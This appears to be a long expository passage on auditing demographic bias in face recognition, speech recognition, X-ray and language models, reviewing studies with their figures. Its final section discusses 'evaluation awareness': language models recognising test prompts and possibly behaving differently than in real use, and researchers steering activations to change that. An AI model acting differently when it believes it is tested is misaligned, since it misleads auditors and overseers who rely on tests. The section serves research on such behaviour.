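| Good pictures | 0.135% / 0.62% | 0.135% / 0.62% |
| Degraded pictures | 0.0032% / 0.023% | 2.3% / 6.7% |

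This has the same effect on FMR as raising the threshold from 3 to 4 did in the earlier example, where the difference almost disappeared but the ratio grew. For FNMR, the difference grows from about half a percentage point to more than four, and the ratio falls from 4.6 to 2.9. A narrower gap in false positives therefore doesn't mean that the matcher has become better at telling people in group B apart. If the police lowered the threshold to get more leads from bad pictures, the false positives would return.

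The experiment changes little except the picture, which makes it less realistic. Each genuine pair appears to consist of one picture and a degraded copy of it, so the person's age and hair are the same in both. The matcher also had to score pictures in which the detector found no face, whereas many real systems would record a failure to acquire. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions. A test with a gallery of 167 faces only weakly supports this, because the British police search about 19 million photographs.

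### The same degradation on real mugshots

In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) blurred and shrunk real mugshots from the MORPH collection. They used each person's newest picture as the probe and the older ones as the gallery, and tested three matchers. They set no match threshold and counted how often the top result was the wrong person even though the right one was in the gallery.

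These errors increased sharply once the images were degraded enough. With ArcFace, the rate for both black and white women was above 1% at the strongest blur, and above 10% with probes shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The rate differed much more between women and men than between black and white people.

False positives rose with degradation in one experiment and mostly fell in the other. Much of the conflict comes from how each experiment defined a false positive. With a threshold, a stranger counts only if their score is high enough. In a search for the top result, the stranger only has to outscore the right person, which gets easier as the right person's score falls. An auditor should therefore test degraded pictures with the same search rule that the police force under review uses. If the force takes the top candidates regardless of score, the results on real mugshots are the better guide.

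The definition may not explain everything. False positives in Cuellar and colleagues' study could fall only if fewer strangers scored above the threshold, but Bhatta and colleagues found that blur hardly changed the score of the most similar stranger. Grother gives an example of a tiny picture that produces a high score for two strangers, which suggests that poor image quality can even increase false matches. The evidence that blur causes missed matches, and more of them for women, is stronger than the evidence that it reduces false matches.

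### Did the edit change only what it should?

An image editor told to change only one feature may change others too. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a prompt that tells an image editor to change race and gender but preserve pose, clothing, expression, approximate age and background. An auditor who uses such a prompt still has to measure whether any of the features meant to be preserved changed.

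A useful first check is to run the editing software without changing anything. To turn a head, Cuellar and colleagues' software converted each picture into the generator's list of numbers and then rebuilt it. Even with no turn, the rebuilt pictures and their error rates differed slightly from the originals. The team corrected for this by adding one fixed amount to all the error rates for pose. An auditor should correct each group's error rates separately, because rebuilding may distort some groups' faces more than others.

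People can then rate the edited pictures for realism and unwanted changes, without seeing the matcher's results. The auditor should publish how many pictures the raters reject in each group. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) does this for photographs edited to change the person's gender. If the raters reject far more edited pictures of women than of men, the remaining women may be the ones whose faces are easiest to edit, and perhaps also to recognise.

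If a matcher is used to check whether an edited face still shows the same person, the pictures that fail may be errors that the test should count. *GANDiff FR* has this weakness because its generator uses a face recognition network to preserve identity. Similar matchers may therefore perform unusually well on its faces.

Makeup edits have the same problem. *MakeupMirror* (2026) presents a makeup-editing tool that changed skin tone about half as much as an earlier one, a clear improvement for an audit. Its edited faces also scored about 60% higher for similarity to the originals. That could mean fewer unwanted changes, but real makeup also lowers similarity, so a tool built to keep the score high might remove part of the effect under study. Making the same edit with two tools helps, because if a gap appears with only one, the tool is a likely cause.

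The group labels on generated faces also need checking. Cuellar and colleagues assumed theirs were correct, but only 2,298 of the 44,438 faces they kept were labelled "Black". If FairFace had mislabelled 1% of the white faces as black, about one in seven of those 2,298 would have been white. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested FairFace on faces generated from prompts that named a gender, race and age. This is a sensible check, but a generator may respond to such a prompt with a stereotypical face that is unusually easy to label.

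Even a perfectly controlled edit can produce a picture unlike anything in the matcher's training data. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) divided real photographs into frequency bands, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail, and removed one band at a time. The bands that most affected the similarity score differed by ethnicity. But they warn that their matchers were not trained on such pictures and might respond to them abnormally. They also scaled the results so that the effects for every pair of photos had the same total, so the comparison shows which bands mattered most for each group, but not whether removing them harmed one group more than another.

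The best check on a digital edit is to make the same change physically and photograph it. Tian and colleagues did this on a small scale, using an older set of photographs that included people in real sunglasses. Their digital sunglasses lowered the scores less than the real ones did, possibly because real lenses have strong reflections. They took this as evidence that the app preserved identity, but it also suggests that their main experiment underestimated the harm. An auditor could photograph a few dozen women and men with and without real sunglasses, add digital sunglasses to the bare-faced pictures, and compare the drops in score for each group. If the real and digital drops match in both groups, the auditor can reasonably use the app on thousands of other photographs. If they match for men but not for women, the app itself would create a gap between the groups.

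## Retraining the model on different data

Matched and edited photographs change what the matcher compares, but not the matcher itself. If the training data explanation is right, the problem is in the matcher. A direct test of that explanation is to train new matchers on different collections of faces and run them all on the same test pictures.

Developers usually train a matcher by giving it a temporary final layer with one output for each person in the training set. The network learns to assign each photograph to the right person. The developer then removes the final layer and keeps the part that produces embeddings. If the training set contains 50,000 Europeans and 500 West Africans, the network needs fine details to tell the Europeans apart, but coarser details may be enough for the West Africans. If so, when a passport gate compares two West African strangers, their embeddings lie close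 together and their impostor score is high. At a shared threshold, West Africans then have a higher FMR than Europeans.

If this is right, adding West Africans to the training set should lower the group's impostor scores on unchanged test pictures, and a matcher trained mostly on West Africans should have the opposite gap. Adding new people should also help more than adding photographs of people already in the set.

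### Where the algorithm was developed

Commercial developers usually keep their training sets secret, so researchers have used the place where an algorithm was developed as a stand-in for its training data. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) studied algorithms from a 2006 NIST test. They combined the scores of five algorithms from China, Japan and Korea into one set, and the scores of eight from France, Germany and the United States into another. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the East Asian combination was more accurate on East Asian faces than on white faces, and the reverse was true of the Western combination. In a second test, which used 80 pairs matched for sex and age and measured accuracy across all thresholds, both combinations were more accurate on white faces than on East Asian faces, but the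 gap was far larger for the Western combination.

Both combinations used the same pictures, so bad photographs of one group can't by themselves explain why the two ranked the groups differently. NIST's 2019 results fit the same pattern. Some of the Chinese algorithms with low false match rates on East Asian faces had higher rates on white faces, and Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a proxy for the race of the people in its training data.

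The place where an algorithm was developed is a loose proxy for the data it was trained on. Phillips and colleagues had no access to the training sets. All the developers had taken part in an earlier contest with a dataset that was 70% white and 22% East Asian, and they had probably trained on its images. The training-data explanation therefore relies on the East Asian developers having used additional faces, which they may or may not have done. Other things also vary with place of development. A company may test early versions on local faces and keep the ones that work best, or tune its software to the cameras that local customers own. Either practice could make the software more accurate on local faces even if every company trained on the same data.

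### Training on women, men and mixtures of both

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training the matchers themselves. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 matchers using one common network design. They combined three loss functions (formulas that score the network's mistakes during training) with two collections of web photographs. For each combination, they trained one matcher on the full collection, one on a version with equal numbers of women and men, and five on smaller sets with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% men. The five smaller sets from each collection had the same total number of people and images.

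The table gives FNMR on mugshots for the most accurate combination of loss function and collection, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000.

| Men in training set | White men / women | Black men / women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.09% / 2.29% | 5.21% / 1.65% |
| 25% | 1.41% / 2.43% | 0.57% / 1.15% |
| 50% | 0.76% / 2.55% | 0.28% / 1.56% |
| 75% | 0.79% / 3.49% | 0.22% / 1.42% |
| 100% | 0.50% / 5.06% | 0.19% / 2.12% |

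Compared with training on equal numbers of men and women, training only on men doubled the false non-match rate (FNMR) for white women, and training only on women multiplied the rate for white men by twelve.

But equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy. Women's FNMR was still more than three times men's in mugshots of white people and more than five times men's in mugshots of black people. The top and bottom rows are stronger evidence against a simple shortage of women as the explanation. A matcher trained only on women had an error rate of 2.29% on white women, while one trained only on men had an error rate of 0.50% on white men. If each sex's share of the training set were the whole explanation, these two rates should be about the same.

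With this combination, the set with 25% men and 75% women came closest to equal accuracy on all four groups of test photographs. The paper's abstract attributes this result to a set with more men, which contradicts its tables and conclusion. In the white mugshots, accuracy became more equal mostly because the matcher got worse on men. Men's FNMR nearly doubled compared with the 50% set, while women's barely changed.

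The extra women in the training data may also have compensated for a problem that was not caused by having too few women. For example, if hair hides more of women's faces, a matcher may need more examples of women to become as accurate on women as on men. Training on 75% women would then shrink the gap even though hair had caused it.

Removing images to balance a training set can also raise error rates for both men and women. The larger collection contained 59,563 men and 22,499 women. When Albiero and colleagues removed enough men to equalise the numbers, FNMR in the white mugshots rose from 0.19% to 0.35% for men and from 0.61% to 0.91% for women. The photographs of men had evidently helped the matcher recognise women too. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, also warn about discarding good data, and describe a consensus that unbalanced training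 sets are not the only cause of group gaps and that balancing them does not fully remove the gaps.

A group can be underrepresented in a training set because the set has few people from it or few photographs of each person. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) varied these separately in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*. They trained models on celebrity photographs and measured how often the closest image in a gallery showed the right person. The accuracy gap between women and men closed when about 10% of the people in the training set were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the gap was smallest when about 20% of the images were of men. The best mix therefore depends on what the experimenter varies, and probably also on the test and the pictures, so 25% is not a general rule.

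Cherepanova and colleagues also tested untrained networks, which still did better on men in a balanced test set. Training data can't have caused that gap, so it must come from the test pictures, perhaps in combination with the network's design. We can't infer from this how much of a trained matcher's gap has the same source, because an untrained network may respond strongly to hair or background that training would teach it to ignore.

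Their results show how an audit of a search system can miss bias. Researchers often split one collection at random into training and test sets, so a group that is rare in one is rare in the other. Having few women in the training set makes the matcher worse on women, but having few women in the test gallery leaves fewer people to confuse them with. These effects can partly or entirely cancel out, so the matcher may look fair until someone uses it with a different gallery.

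### Balancing by race

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained matchers on one racial group at a time, using a collection with 7,000 people in each of four groups. They tested each matcher on 6,000 pairs per group. For matchers trained with the ArcFace method, the table gives the percentage of pairs classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

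| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

For African and Caucasian faces, training on the same group worked best by a wide margin, as the explanation predicts. Surprisingly, matchers trained on African or Caucasian faces recognised Asian faces better than matchers trained on Asian faces did. The spread across the five runs was well under one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain this result.

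The Asian training pictures may have been less useful. Matchers trained on them also did worst on all three other groups. Gwilliam and colleagues found that faces filled more of the picture in the Asian and Indian training images than in the African and Caucasian ones, whose framing was closer to that of the test images. A matcher trained on tightly framed faces may do badly on more loosely framed ones, regardless of race.

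They then trained on 89 mixtures, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. Their main example compares an equal mixture with one that was 30% African and 23.3% each of the other three groups. Average accuracy was the same, but the variance between the four groups' accuracies fell from 13.5 with the equal mixture to 8.2 with the other.

This result is weaker than it looks, because Gwilliam and colleagues apparently trained only once on each mixture. In a neighbouring mixture with 28% African people, the variance was 12.2. Most of the difference between 12.2 and 8.2 came from accuracy on Caucasian faces, which was 80.5% in one run and 79.3% in the other. The two mixtures contained 1,166 and 1,167 Caucasian people, so chance differences between training runs are a more plausible explanation than one additional person.

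Another of their experiments contradicts the prediction about new people. Starting from 2,500 people per group with ten pictures each, they added 12,500 pictures to one group, either five more of each existing person or ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding pictures of existing people improved accuracy more than adding new people in all but one comparison. At least in this small collection, the matcher seems to have lacked enough examples of how one person's appearance varies, not only enough different people.

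### What equal numbers can hide

Equal numbers of people and images don't guarantee equally good pictures, as *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* shows with test sets. One popular set, BFW, has equal numbers of people and images across eight groups. At a threshold chosen from white men's scores, Asian women's FMR on BFW was 53 times white men's. Wu and Bowyer drew their own set from the same larger collection. Its numbers are unequal, but they controlled pose, brightness and image quality, and cleaned the identity labels. On that set the ratio was 16. For black women the ratio fell only from 36 to 30, so the picture differences they controlled for can't account for most of that gap.

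A test set meant to compare groups on good photographs should have few profile views and dark pictures, but a training set benefits from such variety, as Wu and Bowyer note about pose. We can infer that the developer should try to give every group the same range of poses, lighting and ages, along with equally accurate identity labels. If an experiment balances only the amount of data per group and the gap remains, the training data could still be the cause.

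Wu and Bowyer also tested two public ArcFace matchers that had the same network size but were trained on different image collections. With the newer collection, Glint360K, the false non-match rate (FNMR) fell from 18.4% to 10.0% for Asian women and from 6.9% to 3.2% for Asian men. The gap shrank from 11.6 percentage points to 6.8, but the women's rate rose from 2.7 to 3.1 times the men's.

### Changing the network instead of the data

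In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) kept the data fixed and changed the network. They trained 29 network designs on gender-balanced sets of celebrity photographs, varying the loss function and training settings, for 355 runs in total. For each picture, they counted how many images of other people lay closer to it than the nearest image of the same person. Their main measure of unfairness, rank disparity, is the difference between the average count for women and the average count for men.

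Designs with similar accuracy often had different gaps. Among the reasonably accurate designs, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 in one collection and 0.29 in the other. The researchers then used software to search for better designs and settings, and checked the best ones on separate test data. This check avoids one weakness of Kurz and colleagues' search for photographs without a gap.

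Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in network designs, but their experiment supports the narrower claim that the design affects the size of the gap. They did not vary the data, so they can't tell how much a different training set would have changed it. The design and the data may act together, as the camera and the old face detector did at the kiosk.

The new designs are also less clearly superior than the paper suggests. On one collection, the best new network was slightly fairer than an existing network (a rank disparity of 0.23 versus 0.27) but slightly less accurate (an error rate of 3.66% versus 3.56%). When the researchers retrained each of the leading networks from three random starting points, some designs gave very different results between runs.

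One of their comparisons is a good warning against inferring the cause of a gap from its cure. An existing method deliberately gives wrong labels to some training pictures of the group that the matcher recognises better. Applied to one of the new networks, it cut rank disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 and raised the error rate from 3.25% to 5.20%. Nobody would conclude that correct labels had caused the original gap. A gap that closes after a change in the racial or gender mix likewise shows that the change works, but not that the old mix was at fault. (With two other networks, the wrong labels more than doubled the disparity.)

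### Features or final layer?

Retraining a whole network is expensive and sometimes unnecessary. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested this in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* with five models that classify facial expressions instead of comparing faces. They tried the models, all trained almost entirely on adults, on photographs of children.

The earlier layers of these models turn the picture into a list of numbers, the features. The final layer, which these models keep, turns the features into a label such as "fear" or "surprise". Errors on children could arise because the features lack the necessary information or because the final layer uses it incorrectly. To find out which, the researchers froze the earlier layers and trained a new, simple final layer, called a linear probe, on photographs of 108 children. They tested it on 46 other children.

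Replacing the final layers raised the five models' accuracy from 48–66% to 75–91%. OpenFace 3.0, initially the least accurate, rose from 48% to 86%. The features therefore already contained much of the information needed to classify the children's expressions.

A large share of the errors involved open mouths, which the models tended to label as surprise. In one model, accuracy on open-mouthed faces was 49% when the final layer was retrained only on adults and 85% when it was retrained on both adults and children. Across the five models, retraining on both groups lowered accuracy on adults by at most 1.5 percentage points. Most of the gain came with the first 10 to 25 children, so the remedy requires only photographing a few dozen children in the place where the model will be used, labeling the photos, and refitting one layer.

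It is less clear that the experiment explains a gap between children and adults. The original models were right about 49% to 64% of the time on the main collection of children, and 44% to 68% of the time on a standard set of adults. The two sets of pictures differ greatly in difficulty, and Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no adults photographed under the same conditions. The new final layer may have adapted to the lighting, instructions and labelling of one collection as well as to children. Final layers trained on three collections of children brought little or no improvement on a fourth, and sometimes lowered accuracy. A useful control would be to photograph adults in the same way and refit the layer for them too. If accuracy on adults rose as much, the adjustment would have little to do with age.

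The remedy doesn't transfer directly to a face matcher, because its developer has already removed the final layer. But an auditor with access to the embeddings could run a similar test by learning a linear adjustment to them from some people in the group with the high FMR, then testing it on other people in that group. If strangers became much easier to tell apart, and a comparison group gained less from its own adjustment, the embeddings already held information that the usual way of comparing them didn't use. If nothing improved, the problem would more likely be in the earlier layers, although a linear adjustment can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

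### What an auditor can test

A developer, or an auditor with the developer's cooperation, could test the training data explanation like this:

1. Choose several mixes of the groups, keeping the network, the settings and the total numbers of people and images the same.
2. Check that the groups' training pictures are alike in quality, variety and label accuracy.
3. Train several matchers on each mix, with different random starting points and different random selections of people.
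4. Run them all on the same test pictures, and report each group's impostor scores, FMR and FNMR at one shared threshold.
5. Compare the differences between mixes with the differences between repeated runs on the same mix.

The repeated runs matter because the effects can be small. In the white mugshots, moving from 50% to 25% men cut the FNMR gap by about 0.8 points, but Albiero and colleagues trained only once per setting. Suppose the gap varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a change of 0.8 could easily be chance. With five runs per setting, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be about 0.3, and the same change would be fairly convincing. The agreement across the four groups of test photographs is weaker evidence than four independent results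 would be, because the same trained matchers produced all four.

The shared threshold matters because NIST blames training data mainly for the gap in false matches. Albiero and colleagues fixed the FMR and reported how many genuine pairs still matched, Gwilliam and colleagues combined both errors into one accuracy figure, and the other two teams counted nearest neighbours. These are reasonable measures of how well a matcher separates people, but Grother and colleagues complained in 2019 that fixing the FMR hides the differences that a single threshold produces. The retraining experiments therefore leave NIST's explanation for those differences largely untested.

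Most auditors can't retrain a commercial matcher, but they can test indirectly whether training data causes the gap. If it does, matchers from developers with different data should rank the groups differently on the same pictures. An identical ranking from every matcher would suggest that the cause is the pictures or the faces, unless the developers all trained on similarly skewed collections. When a supplier releases a version trained on more faces from one group, the auditor can check whether that group's impostor scores fall relative to other groups', though the supplier may also have changed the network.

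Albiero and colleagues have also released their trained matchers. An auditor can run the five versions, whose training data ranged from 0 to 100% men, on photographs from the airport's own gates. If the gap hardly changes between versions, the gender mix of the training data is unlikely to be the main cause for that type of matcher and those photographs. The supplier's product may still behave differently, and only the supplier can retrain it.

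## Applying the same tests to speech, medical and language models

Most auditors can't retrain commercial speech, medical or language software either, but they can still use matching and editing, with small changes, because these tests need only inputs and outputs. Researchers can also change the numbers inside a language model while it runs, which is somewhat like retraining a single part of it.

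### Speech recognition: the words or the sound?

Speech recognition software turns recordings into text. Testers usually measure it by the word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of words the speaker said, *S* the number the software replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, and *I* the number it added.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 excerpts from each group by speaker age, speaker gender and excerpt length. The average word error rate was 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

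The systems might have failed on the words black speakers chose or on the way they pronounced them. Koenecke and colleagues checked three possibilities:

- **Vocabulary.** The systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words that each group used.
- **Grammar.** Three public language models, standing in for the commercial ones, predicted the black speakers' word sequences *better* than the white speakers'.
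- **Sound.** The researchers found 206 short phrases that black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words. Averaged over the five systems, WER was about 19% for black speakers and 10% for white speakers, so the ratio was as large as before.

The last check uses an unusually closely matched test set. It rules out wording as an explanation, but not differences in the sound, including those caused by recording equipment. The black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, and the interviews in one town, Princeville, were recorded on cassette. The cassettes can't explain the whole gap, because the Washington, DC, interviews were digital and still had a median WER of 31%, against 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. In Rochester, where black speakers used the fewest features of African American English, the median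 was only 20%. This suggests that dialect is a mediator between race and errors, although the Rochester sample had just 13 people.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removed the regional difference by testing only speakers from the Pacific Northwest, who all read the same word list. Across four commercial systems from 2022, the mean WER was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap is smaller than in 2020, but the task was easier and the systems were different, so we can't attribute the change to region. There were also only four speakers per group, and with IBM's system the two groups had the same WER.

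The gap was still there in 2026. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, ran nine openly available models on Fair-Speech, a collection of voice commands from Meta. Black speakers had the highest WER with every model. With the most accurate one, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, it was 8.5% for black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The difference is under 6 percentage points, compared with 16 in 2020, but the ratio has grown from 1.8 to 3. (Short commands are easier than interviews, so this isn't a clean trend.)

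Veliche, Huang and colleagues, who created Fair-Speech, say in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) that participants made up their own commands in response to broad prompts. Wording could therefore contribute to the differences in error rates, although Ginjala and colleagues say that everyone read the same sentences, which would rule it out. Gender could also contribute, since far more of the black speakers' recordings came from men, who had higher error rates overall.

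The gap in WER between black and white speakers was much smaller with OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 than with the previous version. Veliche and colleagues measured 9.5% for black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers with the previous version. On the same collection, Ginjala and colleagues measured 10.3% and 9.4% with Whisper-large-v3, a difference small enough to be chance, and they credit the larger model with a genuine improvement. But if both teams counted errors in the same way, the gap narrowed because the newer model got much worse on white speakers.

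Splitting WER into its parts can also help find a cause. On Indian-accented recordings from another collection, Whisper-large-v3 had a higher WER than the much smaller Whisper-small, 19.0% against 17.6%. It replaced fewer words with wrong ones (8.3% against 12.9%) but added far more that nobody had said (9.6% against 3.2%). Many of these additions were phrases repeated in a loop, such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of". A developer who looked only at the total might collect more Indian-accented speech to improve how well the model recognizes words, when the bigger problem is that it generates extra text.

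Ginjala and colleagues also degraded the recordings, much as other researchers blurred mugshots. Silencing 30% of each Fair-Speech recording narrowed the ratio between ethnic groups for all nine models, mainly because WER became very high for every group. On the other collection, moderate noise widened the gap between accents for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell slightly for Canadian ones, so a gap measured on clean recordings may understate the gap in noisy settings.

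Newer speech recognition systems don't reliably treat accents more equally. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of second-language and British Isles accents. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two sets. Developers may not notice the gap, because they considered accent diversity in only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in their own reports.

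### X-rays: the patient or the machine?

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely reporting that a patient is healthy. This is usually the more dangerous of the two errors a network can make when reading chest X-rays, because the patient may get no treatment.

Networks can also learn to predict a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* tested whether body-mass index explains this. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and predicting race from body-mass index alone gave 0.55. The image models reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 even among patients with similar body-mass index, so it can't be the main clue.

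Differences in how hospitals take X-rays may also explain why a model performs differently across groups. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings for taking and processing images influenced models trained to predict race. Adjusting for differences in these settings, without using patients' race, reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between racial groups.

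Suppose, for example, that a model misses 10% of disease cases in X-rays from fixed machines and 20% in those from portable machines, whatever the patient's race. The hospital uses portable machines for 60% of black patients with the disease and 30% of white ones. The model then misses 16% of cases in black patients and 13% in white patients. If the hospital lowers the threshold for portable X-rays until the model misses 10% of those cases too, the gap disappears. The hospital can do this without classifying patients by race, because it knows which machine took each X-ray. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms on portable X-rays, and black patients would get a larger share of these.

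In this example, the model doesn't use race. The type of machine would both help a network predict race and cause the missed diagnoses, so a network's ability to predict race doesn't show that it diagnoses by race. A more direct test is to process the same X-ray in two ways, for example with different contrast or cropping, and compare the disease scores.

Some comparisons are harder to make in medicine than in face recognition. An auditor can photograph a traveller with eleven cameras in one day, but shouldn't X-ray a patient again just to test a machine. Comparing existing images from different machines introduces confounders, since hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move. Models can also use location as a shortcut, and *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that predicted pneumonia by learning where the X-ray was taken.

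Labels are also a bigger worry for medical models than for face recognition. Fingerprints can often settle whether two photographs show the same person, but the diagnosis treated as correct is usually a doctor's opinion. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate on that group, and an audit that uses those diagnoses will miss the gap.

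### Asking a language model to compare two faces

Some language models accept pictures as well as text, so people can use them to match faces. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) showed nine small open models two faces at a time, asked how likely the faces were to belong to the same person on a scale from 0 to 100, and used the answer as the similarity score. They left out one model because it gave only two different scores.

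The group with the highest equal error rate depended on the photographs. White people had the highest rate for five of the eight models in a collection called IJB-C, while African people had the highest rate for all eight in another collection, RFW. Anyone who claims that one of these models "is biased against" a particular group therefore needs to say which photographs it was tested on.

IJB-C has about 20 images per person or template, while RFW has fewer than four. This matters because the researchers averaged the scores over all the images of each person. If the number of images also differs *between groups* within IJB-C, that alone could make one group look easier to recognise. An auditor could check by using the same number of images for everybody. For FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate model, the IJB-C error rates were 4.7% for African people and 5.5% for white people, a difference that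 could easily be due to sampling error. In the 670 comparisons between African people, 4.7% is about 31 errors and 5.5% would be about 37.

In the threshold check on RFW, FaceLLM-8B's equal error rates ranged from 21% for Asian people to 35% for African people when each group had its own threshold. At a single shared threshold, the published ratio and difference imply that the false match rate ranged from about 13% in one group to 61% in another. Much of the gap in false matches therefore comes from one group's scores being higher overall, but the model is also worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones in some groups.

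The model that looked fairest on RFW, Ovis1.5, had an error rate of 49%, about the same as tossing a coin for everyone.

### Swapping the name on a résumé

Language models also help employers screen job applicants. In a name-swap audit, the auditor gives the model the same résumé under two names and compares how often it recommends an interview. This applies Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on employers to software. It avoids the trouble with editing a face, because a name is separate text that the auditor can change without altering anything else.

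However, names can also hint at age, because they go in and out of fashion, and at class, because some are more common in richer or poorer families. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to read a name as black if it was more common among the children of highly educated black mothers. The most recognisable black names may therefore also signal a poorer background. If an audit compares them with white names that don't, a model that favours middle-class applicants will produce a racial gap even if race itself has no influence.

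The auditor can use many names for each race, matched on typical birth year and parents' education. Swapping names of the same race but different class would show how much class matters by itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object that class may be part of what a name conveys about race, so the auditor should report the gap between races with and without the matching.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such audits predict behaviour in realistic use. All their prompts told the model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models recommended black and white candidates at rates that differed by less than 2 percentage points. When the prompt also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and three commercial models,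 GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

One possible cause was the language about diversity in the company's description. Karvonen and Marks removed it from Meta's description and kept the rest, and gaps of a similar size remained. They also examined 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so asking a model for its reasons can't replace swapping the demographic signal.

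The threshold could explain part of the change. A yes-or-no answer works like a score with a cut-off, and a prompt that makes the model stricter raises the cut-off. Suppose a black-sounding name raises the score by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the model accepts half of the white candidates, the acceptance rates differ by 8 percentage points. If it accepts 98% of them, the same increase in score creates a gap of less than 1 point. An auditor should therefore report the acceptance rate with each prompt, or compare the probability of "yes" instead of the final answers.

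Karvonen and Marks then changed the open models internally. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for prompts about black candidates and for prompts about white candidates, and took the direction from one average to the other (after some rescaling). They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

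$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here *v* is the original list of activations, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. They did the same for gender. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5, even though the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios.

### Does the model behave differently because it is a test?

Perhaps the company details mattered because they made the prompts look less like a test. A bare résumé with a warning against discrimination resembles a bias test, and a model that classifies it as one may answer more carefully. But the details also lengthened the prompts and changed their content, and either change might have affected the answers in another way.

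In a causal diagram, the model's classification of the prompt as a test or real use is a mediator. The prompt's length, topic and realism may affect the answer through this classification or by other paths. Researchers call a model's ability to classify prompts this way *evaluation awareness*, and they have two main ways to change it.

The simpler method is to rewrite the prompt. The auditor removes signs of a test, such as multiple-choice options or obviously invented names, while trying to keep the task the same. A change in behaviour might still come from the new wording. The other method, steering, leaves the prompt unchanged. Researchers find the direction in the model's activations that separates test prompts from real ones, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race, and push the activations towards "real use". Because the text is identical, its length and topic can't explain any change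 in behaviour.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, tried both methods on six small open models. They took 200 prompts that the models had confidently labelled as tests and counted how often each method changed the label from "test" to "real use".

| Model (smallest first) | Rewriting | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
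| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 15.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.0% | 25.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |
| Average | 48.2% | 27.0% | 70.6% |

Steering worked best on the two largest models. When the smaller models called a prompt a test, they mostly cited its format, while the larger ones more often recognised a known benchmark or reasoned about the question's purpose. Even with both methods, about three in ten prompts kept the "test" label.

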